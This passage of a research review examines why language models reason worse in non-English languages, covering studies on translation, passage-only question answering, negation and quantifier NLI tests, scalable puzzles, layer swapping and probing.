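If misreading causes most of the errors, it should often be visible in the model's reasoning. Kang and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4.1-mini to judge from the reasoning whether the model had understood the question. They counted a question as misunderstood if the model got it wrong without the translation but right with it.

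Its balanced accuracy on the easy problems was 72% for Qwen3-4B but only 52% for GPT OSS 20B, where 50% is chance. Either GPT OSS 20B leaves few visible signs of misreading, or many of the supposed misunderstandings were something else. The second explanation is likely true to some extent because of how misunderstanding is defined. A model that gets a question wrong in one run and right in the next can appear to have misunderstood it even if the translation had no effect.

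A small classifier trained on Qwen3-4B's internal activity did better, at 86%. Kang and colleagues used it to choose which questions to translate. Translating 19% of the questions raised average accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0%, while translating all of them raised it to 89.4%. The classifier is therefore useful for deciding when to translate, regardless of what it detects.

### Applying the division to inference pairs

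Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics and science questions, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried their method on NLI. A tester could simply give the model a pair of Swahili sentences and begin its reasoning with their English translations.

The result would be harder to interpret than in mathematics. After reading the candle problem, the model still has to set up and carry out a calculation, so there is a recognisable point at which reading ends. In many inference pairs, however, the conclusion follows almost directly from the meaning of a word. For example, the premise might be that two dogs are running through a field, and the hypothesis that there are animals outdoors. A model could know that *mbwa* means "dog" and *wanyama* means "animals" but fail to connect the two when it reads them in Swahili. It would make the connection in an English version, because it has read many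 English sentences in which dogs are animals. The calculation would count this improvement as understanding, even though the missing step, that dogs are animals, is the inference the item tests.

The choice of English text matters more in NLI as well. The original English pair would undo any mistranslation that had made the copied label wrong. It would also bring back repeated words that the translators had varied, and with them a hint about the answer. A tester could keep these effects apart by running four versions of each item:

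| Version | What changes from the version above |
|---|---|
| Swahili pair | |
| Swahili pair with a new English translation made from the Swahili | The model no longer has to read Swahili or draw conclusions from it |
| Swahili pair with the original English pair | Errors and lost word overlap from the translation into Swahili disappear |
| Original English pair only | The model no longer has the Swahili text in its prompt |

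A bilingual person should make the new translation without seeing the original. Otherwise, a machine's mistakes would cause some of the differences between the second and third versions. Etxaniz and colleagues came closest to this comparison for NLI, but they replaced the original text completely and also translated the instructions.

Even with all four versions, the first step would combine reading with inference. To help separate them, the tester could ask the model to translate each pair and have a Swahili speaker check the translation. The model would translate some pairs correctly and label them correctly in English, but label them wrongly in Swahili. A lack of Swahili would not explain these errors, since the model could recover the meaning of the pairs. It might still have misread them when labelling and read them more carefully when asked to translate, so these pairs would be good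 candidates for inference errors but would not prove them.

### Changing only the passage

Another way to narrow down the source of the gap is to keep everything in English except the passage, as da Silva and Eicher did in their question-answering study. They used 150 articles published by Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators work in an unusually large number of languages. The study covers English, Portuguese as a well-resourced comparison, and 16 target languages from Basque to Fon, which is spoken mainly in Benin.

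Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered questions that required some inference or interpretation. The average score was 0.456 with English passages and 0.078 lower with passages in the target languages (95% interval 0.072 to 0.084), a relative drop of about 17%. All five models had a gap, ranging from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5, which also had the highest English score.

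The size of this gap is hard to interpret because of how answers are scored. Token-F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and it penalises both missing and extra words. If the reference is "They abandoned the valley", the equally good answer "They left the valley" scores 0.75 when every word is counted.

The overlap score probably favours English passages. A language model wrote most of the questions and reference answers from the English articles, so a model that reads the English version can copy the right words, while one that reads the Portuguese version has to choose its own English words even if it understands the passage perfectly. The Portuguese gap was 0.061, more than three-quarters of the average for the target languages, which would be surprising if the score mainly measured understanding. Two language models that classified the errors also marked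 many answers as correct despite their lower overlap scores than the answers based on English. Da Silva and Eicher report that measures of similar meaning still show a gap, so wording is unlikely to explain all of the gap.

Subtracting the Portuguese gap removes much of the advantage of copying. On average, the target languages were only 0.016 below Portuguese. Ayacucho Quechua was 0.059 below, Aymara 0.048 and Fon 0.043, while Swahili was 0.016 above.

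#### How much the passage helps

A smaller experiment gives a better idea of how much the models actually read. Da Silva and Eicher asked four of the models 36 of the questions without any passage. The models scored 0.285, from general knowledge and clues in the questions. The benefit of a passage is the improvement over that score:

| Passage language | Improvement from the passage | Share of the English improvement |
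|---|---|---|
| English | 0.147 | 100% |
| Swahili | 0.090 | 61% |
| Portuguese | 0.087 | 59% |
| Aymara | 0.026 | 18% |
| Ayacucho Quechua | 0.016 | 11% |
| Fon | 0.006 | 4% |

The models did barely better with a Fon passage than with no passage. The ordinary gap doesn't show this, because a model that can't read Fon still earns the points it would get without the passage. This is another floor effect, and it makes the difference between Fon and Portuguese look much smaller than it is. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample is small and the instructions and settings differed between the two conditions. But a model that gets almost nothing from a passage has no real chance to reason about it, so reading is very probably the main problem in these three languages.

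Comparing question types gives less clear evidence. If reasoning were the main weakness, the gap should be larger on questions that need more of it. But the raw gap was largest for finding a stated fact (0.242) and smaller for combining several paragraphs (0.063) or interpreting the author's purpose (0.044). After putting the levels of question depth on a common scale, Da Silva and Eicher report that the gap rises slightly with depth. Without the lowest level, which consists of simple questions about whether something is true according to the text, the trend is clearly downward.

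This suggests a reading problem, but copying could produce the same pattern. The reference answer to a question about a stated fact is often a phrase from the English article, so exact wording matters most for these questions. In a sample of 40 articles, the gap rose from 0.118 to 0.146 when the models received only the relevant paragraphs, so difficulty finding the right place in a long text is probably not the cause.

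#### Resources, tokens and script

The rank correlation between a language's gap and its resource class was −0.59, with a wide interval from −0.85 to −0.14. The links to tokenisation and script were inconclusive. Languages that needed more tokens than English tended to have somewhat larger gaps (a correlation of 0.46), but the correlation fell to 0.10 once the researchers accounted for resource class. The correlation between gap size and using a non-Latin script was zero.

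These results don't rule out an effect of either. The token counts come from one OpenAI tokeniser, not the five models' own tokenisers, and only three of the languages (Amharic, Georgian and Nepali) use a non-Latin script. With 16 languages, only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

#### Checks on the translations and scores

Poor translations could also lower the scores in the languages with the fewest resources. Da Silva and Eicher describe spot checks in those languages and automatic checks for missing text, though the automatic checks can't detect mistranslations. Their main argument for the quality of the translations is that teams of native speakers translated and reviewed the articles, but the description of that process comes from the publisher.

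The researchers repeated the test with three models on FLORES-200, a collection of professionally translated sentences from other sources. The languages ranked in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.76 for questions of the same type), and Fon, Aymara and Ayacucho Quechua again showed the largest losses. This result is more reassuring because two unrelated groups of translators are unlikely to have made the same mistakes, although both could have had more trouble with these languages.

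People also judged some of the answers. The 177 native English speakers who remained after quality checks agreed very little on how good individual answers were. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.07 for overall adequacy and at most 0.15 on any question. Choosing between two answers seems to have been easier. In 138 clear choices, the judges preferred the answer based on the better-resourced language 62% of the time. This is evidence that a gap exists, but it doesn't establish the gap's exact size. The judges saw only English answers, so their judgments also can't confirm the translations.

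A tester could measure the advantage of copying by having someone paraphrase the English articles. If scores fell by about 0.06 on the paraphrased versions, difficulty understanding Portuguese would explain little of the Portuguese gap. An NLI version of this design, with the premise in another language and the hypothesis in English, would avoid the problem because every correct answer is one of three fixed labels.

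## Testing the inference step directly

Another way to separate reading from reasoning is to keep the sentences very simple and make the logic difficult. If a model still does worse in Swahili on sentences it can hardly misread, faulty inference becomes a more likely cause. A program can generate such items from templates that determine the correct label, so annotators don't have to vote on it.

### Quantifier templates

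Abdaljalil and colleagues wrote English templates around quantifiers such as "all", "some" and "no", with slots for nouns. In an invented example of this style, the premise is "Some nurses are swimmers" and the hypothesis is "No nurses are swimmers". Recognizing the contradiction requires no knowledge of nurses or swimming. They machine-translated the items into Arabic, German, French, Hindi and Swahili and tested six instruction-tuned models. The premise and hypothesis could each be in any of the six languages, which gives 36 combinations, each with 1,000 items.

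Fanar-9B, an Arabic-centred model, scored highest, with 65.1% in English. Phi-4 followed with about 43%, and several others scored near or below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Abdaljalil and colleagues concluded in 2025 that mixing languages doesn't hurt performance and can even improve it. One of their main examples is Gemma-7B, which scored 17.0% when both sentences were in English and 32.9% when the hypothesis was in Hindi. But a model would get about 32.9% by guessing, so the example shows only a rise to chance level.

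The 17.0% is stranger, because a model that always gave the same label would score 33.3%. Gemma must have either favoured wrong labels or given answers that the program didn't accept. The program accepted only an exact match within ten tokens. If Gemma had guessed every time and worded half its answers in ways the program rejected, it would have scored about 17%. The prompt made rejected answers more likely, because it asked whether the hypothesis was entailed, contradicted or "unrelated", but the program accepted only "Neutral" for the third option.

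Some of Gemma's other mixed scores are clearly above chance, with a high of 43.2% for a Hindi premise and a German hypothesis. A model that can do that is unlikely to understand nothing in English, so the English score is probably a poor measure of Gemma's reasoning.

Fanar is a better test of the claim because all its scores are above chance. With an English premise, changing the hypothesis from English to another language lowered its accuracy from 65.1% to between 43.2% (Swahili) and 59.4% (French). Its best mixed-language result, 67.0% for a German premise and a French hypothesis, is only 1.9 points above its English score, a difference that could easily be noise.

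The team dropped the claim in a revised version, *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2026), which marks 33.3% as chance and lists prompting, translation, answer extraction and a preference for certain labels as possible causes. It also describes more lenient scoring that accepts "unrelated" as neutral, but the accuracies for mixed pairs are the same as in 2025. The new rule should change at least a few of them, so they probably still come from the old one.

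#### Equal scores near chance

Llama-3-8B scored close to 30% in every language and between 29.0% and 32.7% on every mixed pair. This is another floor effect. The scores contain no sign that Llama used the sentences at all, so they can't show whether it reasons equally well in all six languages.

The translations are another weak point. Abdaljalil and colleagues compared each English sentence with its translation using an encoder that measures similarity of meaning, and the average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 out of 1. A translation that turned "all" into "some" might still score high because almost everything else in the sentence would stay the same. In the revised version, they acknowledge that translation may have affected quantifiers and negation. Since the items come from a few templates, a bilingual speaker could check them fairly quickly.

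### Pairs that differ only in negation

*Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) used existing English inference pairs and changed only the negation. In one example, the premise is that *Quay* premiered at a cinema in New York City. The model must label two hypotheses, "Quay premiered in LA" and "Quay didn't premiere in LA", as true or false.

The premises come from Bowman and colleagues' photo captions and from a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. A program negated the main verb of each hypothesis, and the team corrected the results by hand. They removed neutral pairs because negating a neutral hypothesis doesn't change its label predictably. This left 6,261 caption items and 2,600 fact items, each with an original and a negated hypothesis. The team machine-translated these items into Czech, German and Ukrainian. The software restricted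 answers to "True" or "False", so no model could lose points for its wording.

The accuracy gap between Czech and English on plain hypotheses includes everything that makes Czech harder for the model. If the gap is larger on negated versions of the same hypotheses, the increase comes from negation or from how the translator handled it. The table gives the gap with English in percentage points, calculated from the average accuracies of the three largest models (Llama 70B, Qwen 72B and Mistral 123B).

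| Premises | Language | Plain hypotheses | Negated hypotheses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia facts | Czech | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Wikipedia facts | German | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Wikipedia facts | Ukrainian | 3.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Photo captions | Czech | 4.4 | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| Photo captions | German | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Photo captions | Ukrainian | 7.2 | 6.6 | −0.6 |

Negation adds less than a point to the gap, except on the Czech captions. Most of the gap exists without it. Translation seems to cause much of the Czech gap without negation, since the same models scored only 0.7 points lower than in English on an older, human-checked Czech translation of the facts. Negation widened that gap to 2.2 points.

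Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that flexible word order makes negation harder, or that models have trouble with sentences in which several words carry one negation, as in the Czech *Nikdo nic neřekl* ("Nobody said anything", literally "nobody nothing didn't-say"). Ukrainian has both features too, but negation didn't widen its gap on the captions. Qwen's English score on the plain captions was suspiciously high, and the team wonders whether the model had seen those items in training. That would make the plain gaps too large and hide some of the effect of negation.

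Negation was still a problem within each language. The three large models lost 9.7 points on English captions when the hypothesis was negated, but only 1.6 on English facts. Some of the caption errors may be defensible. The labels rest on the assumption that a premise that contradicts a hypothesis entails its negation, but a strict reader might not conclude from a caption about a boat sinking in the Pacific that no boat sank in the Atlantic.

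Model size mattered more than language. On the factual items, negation lowered accuracy by 28% of its original value in the smallest Qwen model and by about 4% in the largest. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that models generally scored below baseline on inference tests with negation, but that result is now out of date for large models.

The team reviewed 600 translated items per set and found no systematic errors, but they did find one odd mistranslation. DeepL turned "A man isn't eating pb and j" into a Ukrainian sentence about ice cream with soy beans. It didn't make this error in the sentence without the negation, so even a pair built to differ in one word can differ in more after translation.

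### Puzzles that grow longer

The best evidence that a gap remains even when the sentences are easy comes from longer problems. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) contains five kinds of generated puzzle in English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Tamil, Telugu and Chinese. In one, each room has keys that lead to other rooms, and the model must work out where a given sequence of keys ends. In another, it must rank the players in a tournament from their match results. Each step is trivial, but a puzzle can have hundreds of them.

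An average puzzle uses only about five sentence templates, which native speakers checked. People and rooms have codes such as A1234 instead of names, and the rules for formatting the answer are always in English. Jain and colleagues tested each of four models at 20 levels of difficulty, with 50 puzzles per level in each language.

In every language, accuracy was close to 100% at the easiest levels and close to zero at the hardest. The gaps appeared at the intermediate levels. For some of the puzzles, the table shows the largest gap with English at any point on the fitted curves, in percentage points.

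| Puzzle and model | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Tamil | Telugu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, Gemini 3 Flash | 29.7 | 53.5 | 47.7 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 28.4 |
| Rooms, GLM-5.1 | 12.3 | 22.6 | −6.8 | 43.9 | 42.6 | 6.2 |
| Rooms, Gemma 4 31B | 13.5 | 16.4 | 12.9 | 4.3 | 12.7 | 1.1 |
| Tournament, Gemini 3 Flash | 29.9 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 24.8 | 35.3 | 25.0 |
| Shortest path, GLM-5.1 | −6.8 | −8.0 | −6.0 | −6.8 | −9.5 | −25.5 |

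The standard deviations are considerable, at roughly 5 to 8 points. Picking the largest difference on a curve also exaggerates the gap, since a model equally good in two languages would still differ somewhere by chance. But chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 53.5 points. In the last row, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did much better in Chinese than in English at finding the shortest path between two people in a network of friends.

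#### How errors grow with length

Jain and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy with a formula from earlier work on errors in language models. If *c* is the size of the puzzle, accuracy in language *l* is

f(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here γ is the lower incomplete gamma function and Γ is the ordinary gamma function. *r* reflects the basic error rate and *q* reflects the number of plausible wrong tokens at each step, and both can differ between languages. The curve fitted the data well, with R² above 0.97 for every model and task.

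When *q* is 2, the formula becomes much simpler:

f(c) = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

Suppose *r* is 1/90,000 in English and 50% higher in Telugu. These invented values give the following accuracies:

| Puzzle size | English (%) | Telugu (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99 | 99.75 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 63.2 | 48.7 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

The difference in error rate is the same in every row, but a tester who used only small puzzles would find no gap, and one who used only huge puzzles would find almost none. This is the ceiling and floor problem again, but here the tester can change the difficulty until the gap becomes visible.

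#### Is it reasoning?

Translation is an unlikely cause, because a mistranslated rule should produce wrong answers on small puzzles too. Jain and colleagues also translated templates from the worst-performing languages back into English for the two Gemini models and found no significant change from the original English.

Reading errors are harder to rule out. Easy sentences make misreading rare, but long puzzles give it hundreds of chances to happen. A model that misreads one Hindi sentence in 500 would do very well on a puzzle with 20 sentences and badly on one with 1,000, just as it would if it made occasional logical errors. The models also tended to reason in English, quoting the original text as they went, so these tests rarely show how well they reason in Hindi. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models might do better if they translated the whole puzzle first and then ignored the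 original, but none did this consistently.

Longer token sequences could also contribute to the gaps, although GLM-5.1, whose token counts vary widely between languages, did not necessarily have larger gaps. Differences in reasoning length did not clearly explain the gaps either.

Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, tried to separate finding a fact from combining several. Their generated stories contain sentences such as "John took the football to the garden", scattered among irrelevant text. They conclude that reasoning suffers more than finding as the text grows, especially in languages with non-Latin scripts. When it wrote out its reasoning over 16,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B found single facts 76% of the time in English and 59% on average in six other languages. When it had to chain facts, it scored 30% and 18%. Whether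 finding or chaining suffers more outside English depends on the measure, since the absolute gap is larger for finding (17 points against 12) but the relative loss is larger for chaining (40% against 23%).

Most ordinary NLI pairs take one or two inference steps, and models showed no cross-lingual gap on easy XLGoBench puzzles that were far longer than that. An accumulation of small errors is therefore a good explanation for gaps on long problems but a poor one for a 10-point gap on XNLI.

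### Reasoning about Swahili and reasoning in Swahili

Most tests of the cross-lingual reasoning gap don't distinguish reasoning about a Swahili text, which a model can do in English, from reasoning in Swahili. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) distinguished the two in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* by training separate versions of Qwen3-8B.

They translated about 500,000 English training examples, including the written reasoning, into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. For each language, they trained one model to reason in that language and another to reason in English about questions in that language. They also trained an English-only model. They trained each model on about 10 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming.

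| Language | Question and reasoning in the language (%) | English question, reasoning in the language (%) | Question in the language, English reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 73.9 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The English-only model scored 77.0% on English questions. The French, German, Spanish and Chinese models in the first column were about 4.5 to 6 points behind it, and this gap stayed about the same as training grew from 100 million to 10 billion tokens. Swahili caught up a good deal but was still 10 points behind.

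That gap combines two changes, which the other columns help separate. Putting the French question into English adds 1.4 points, while letting a model reason in English about the French question adds 2.7. For Swahili, the gains are 5.5 and 3.5 points. So the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question for the three European languages, but not for Swahili. This partly agrees with Kang and colleagues, who traced most of the gap to understanding.

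Models score 1.9 to 3.5 points lower when they reason in a language other than English. This gap is smaller than earlier studies reported, probably because those studies used little or no training data. It may be smaller still with better data. A model translated the training examples in separate chunks, so the French model learned from reasoning that was sometimes clumsy or wrong, while the English reasoning was original. Most of the gap comes from competition mathematics. On school mathematics, the Swahili model scored 93.2% reasoning in Swahili, while its counterpart that reasoned in English scored 89.7%.

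#### Swapping the middle layers

Lasbordes and colleagues studied language models that process text through a stack of 36 layers. They found that training in different languages had changed the middle layers in similar ways but the outer layers in different ways. They then replaced ten middle layers of the French model with those of the English model, without any further training.

The combined model still reasoned in French, but its average rose from 72.4% to 74.7%, closing 89% of the gap with English reasoning. The same swap closed the whole gap in Spanish, 83% in German and 60% in Swahili. In Chinese, the swap made many answers switch to English, so the team replaced only eight layers, which closed 27% of the gap. Middle layers from the German or Chinese model did not improve the French one.

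The French figure is slightly inflated, because the team chose which layers to swap partly by comparing scores on the same French tests. They then swapped the same layers for German, Spanish and Swahili, so those results are more convincing. The results suggest that some of what makes English reasoning better doesn't depend on writing in English, since a model can use it while writing in Spanish. None of the five tests is an inference test, but Lasbordes and colleagues have released the models, so it would be easy to run them on XNLI.

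### Reading entailment from inside the model

A model might work out the correct relation between two sentences and still give the wrong answer. Researchers look for this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) trained probes on about 4,400 inference pairs in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese and tested them on another 4,900.

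The thesis compares Olmo 3 7B, trained almost entirely on English, with Tiny Aya Global, a smaller multilingual model. The table shows F1 scores for the models' own answers and for probes on their last layer.

| Model and method | English | Spanish | Dutch | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, prompted | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Olmo, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Aya, prompted | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
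| Aya, probe | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

In Japanese, Olmo scored below 0.26, the score for always answering "neutral". Yet a probe could predict the label from Olmo's internal activity about as well in Japanese as in Dutch. Unreadable replies don't explain the low score, because there were only 125 and the scores exclude them.

Ramos Fernandez also tested probes on languages they weren't trained on. The probes transferred best in the middle layers, which fits the layer-swap results. The exception was Japanese, where probes trained on the other languages did poorly, although probes trained on Japanese worked fairly well on Olmo's activity in those languages. Most probes improved substantially after only two rounds of further training on the new language, even though this barely changed their weights.

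The Japanese dataset was relabelled, and 13.4% of its labels differ from the English ones. This would lower transfer scores, but presumably in both directions, so it doesn't explain why transfer from Japanese worked better than transfer to it. Ramos Fernandez suggests that the English, Spanish and Dutch probes relied partly on features those languages share, such as their script and similar words, while the Japanese probe had to use something more general. Aya was trained on about as much text in Japanese as in Spanish or Dutch, yet Japanese was the outlier, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole reason.

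#### What a probe cannot prove

The probes learned from thousands of labelled examples, which gave them an advantage over the prompted models. The models had to follow the instructions and produce the right word without that training. Some of the difference in the table therefore reflects how the answers were obtained.

A probe might also learn to detect word overlap and negation rather than entailment. In the English pairs, premise and hypothesis share 66% of their words on average in contradictions, 61% in entailments and only 36% in neutral pairs. A probe that detected little overlap could predict "neutral", and one that also detected a negation word could pick out many of the contradictions. Training a classifier on just these two clues would show how much of the 0.82 they can explain.

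As a separate control, Ramos Fernandez gave each noun a random label and trained a second set of probes to predict the label of the first noun in each pair. On Olmo's last layer in Japanese, these probes scored about 0.68, only 0.14 lower than the real ones. The activity evidently contains enough detail for a probe to learn even meaningless labels fairly well, which makes the real probes' score of 0.82 less impressive. The difference was larger in English, at 0.26.

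Similar probes in two languages don't necessarily mean similar reasoning either. The datasets are translations of each other, so the model may represent a sentence and its translation similarly whether or not it compares the sentences within each pair. Training each language's probe on different pairs would help to distinguish similar reasoning from similar sentence representations.

Most importantly, a probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answer changes. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* did this for negation, using 150 sentence pairs per language to find the activity pattern and separate pairs to test it. For NLI, researchers could find the pattern that separates entailment from contradiction in English and add it while Olmo reads a Japanese pair. If Olmo's answer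 changed to match the added pattern, the model would be using much the same pattern in both languages.

A simpler test should come first, in which Olmo labels the same Japanese pairs with the instructions and answer words in English. If its score rose from 0.17 to around 0.6, the low score would be mostly due to the Japanese instructions or answer words rather than to weak inference in Japanese.
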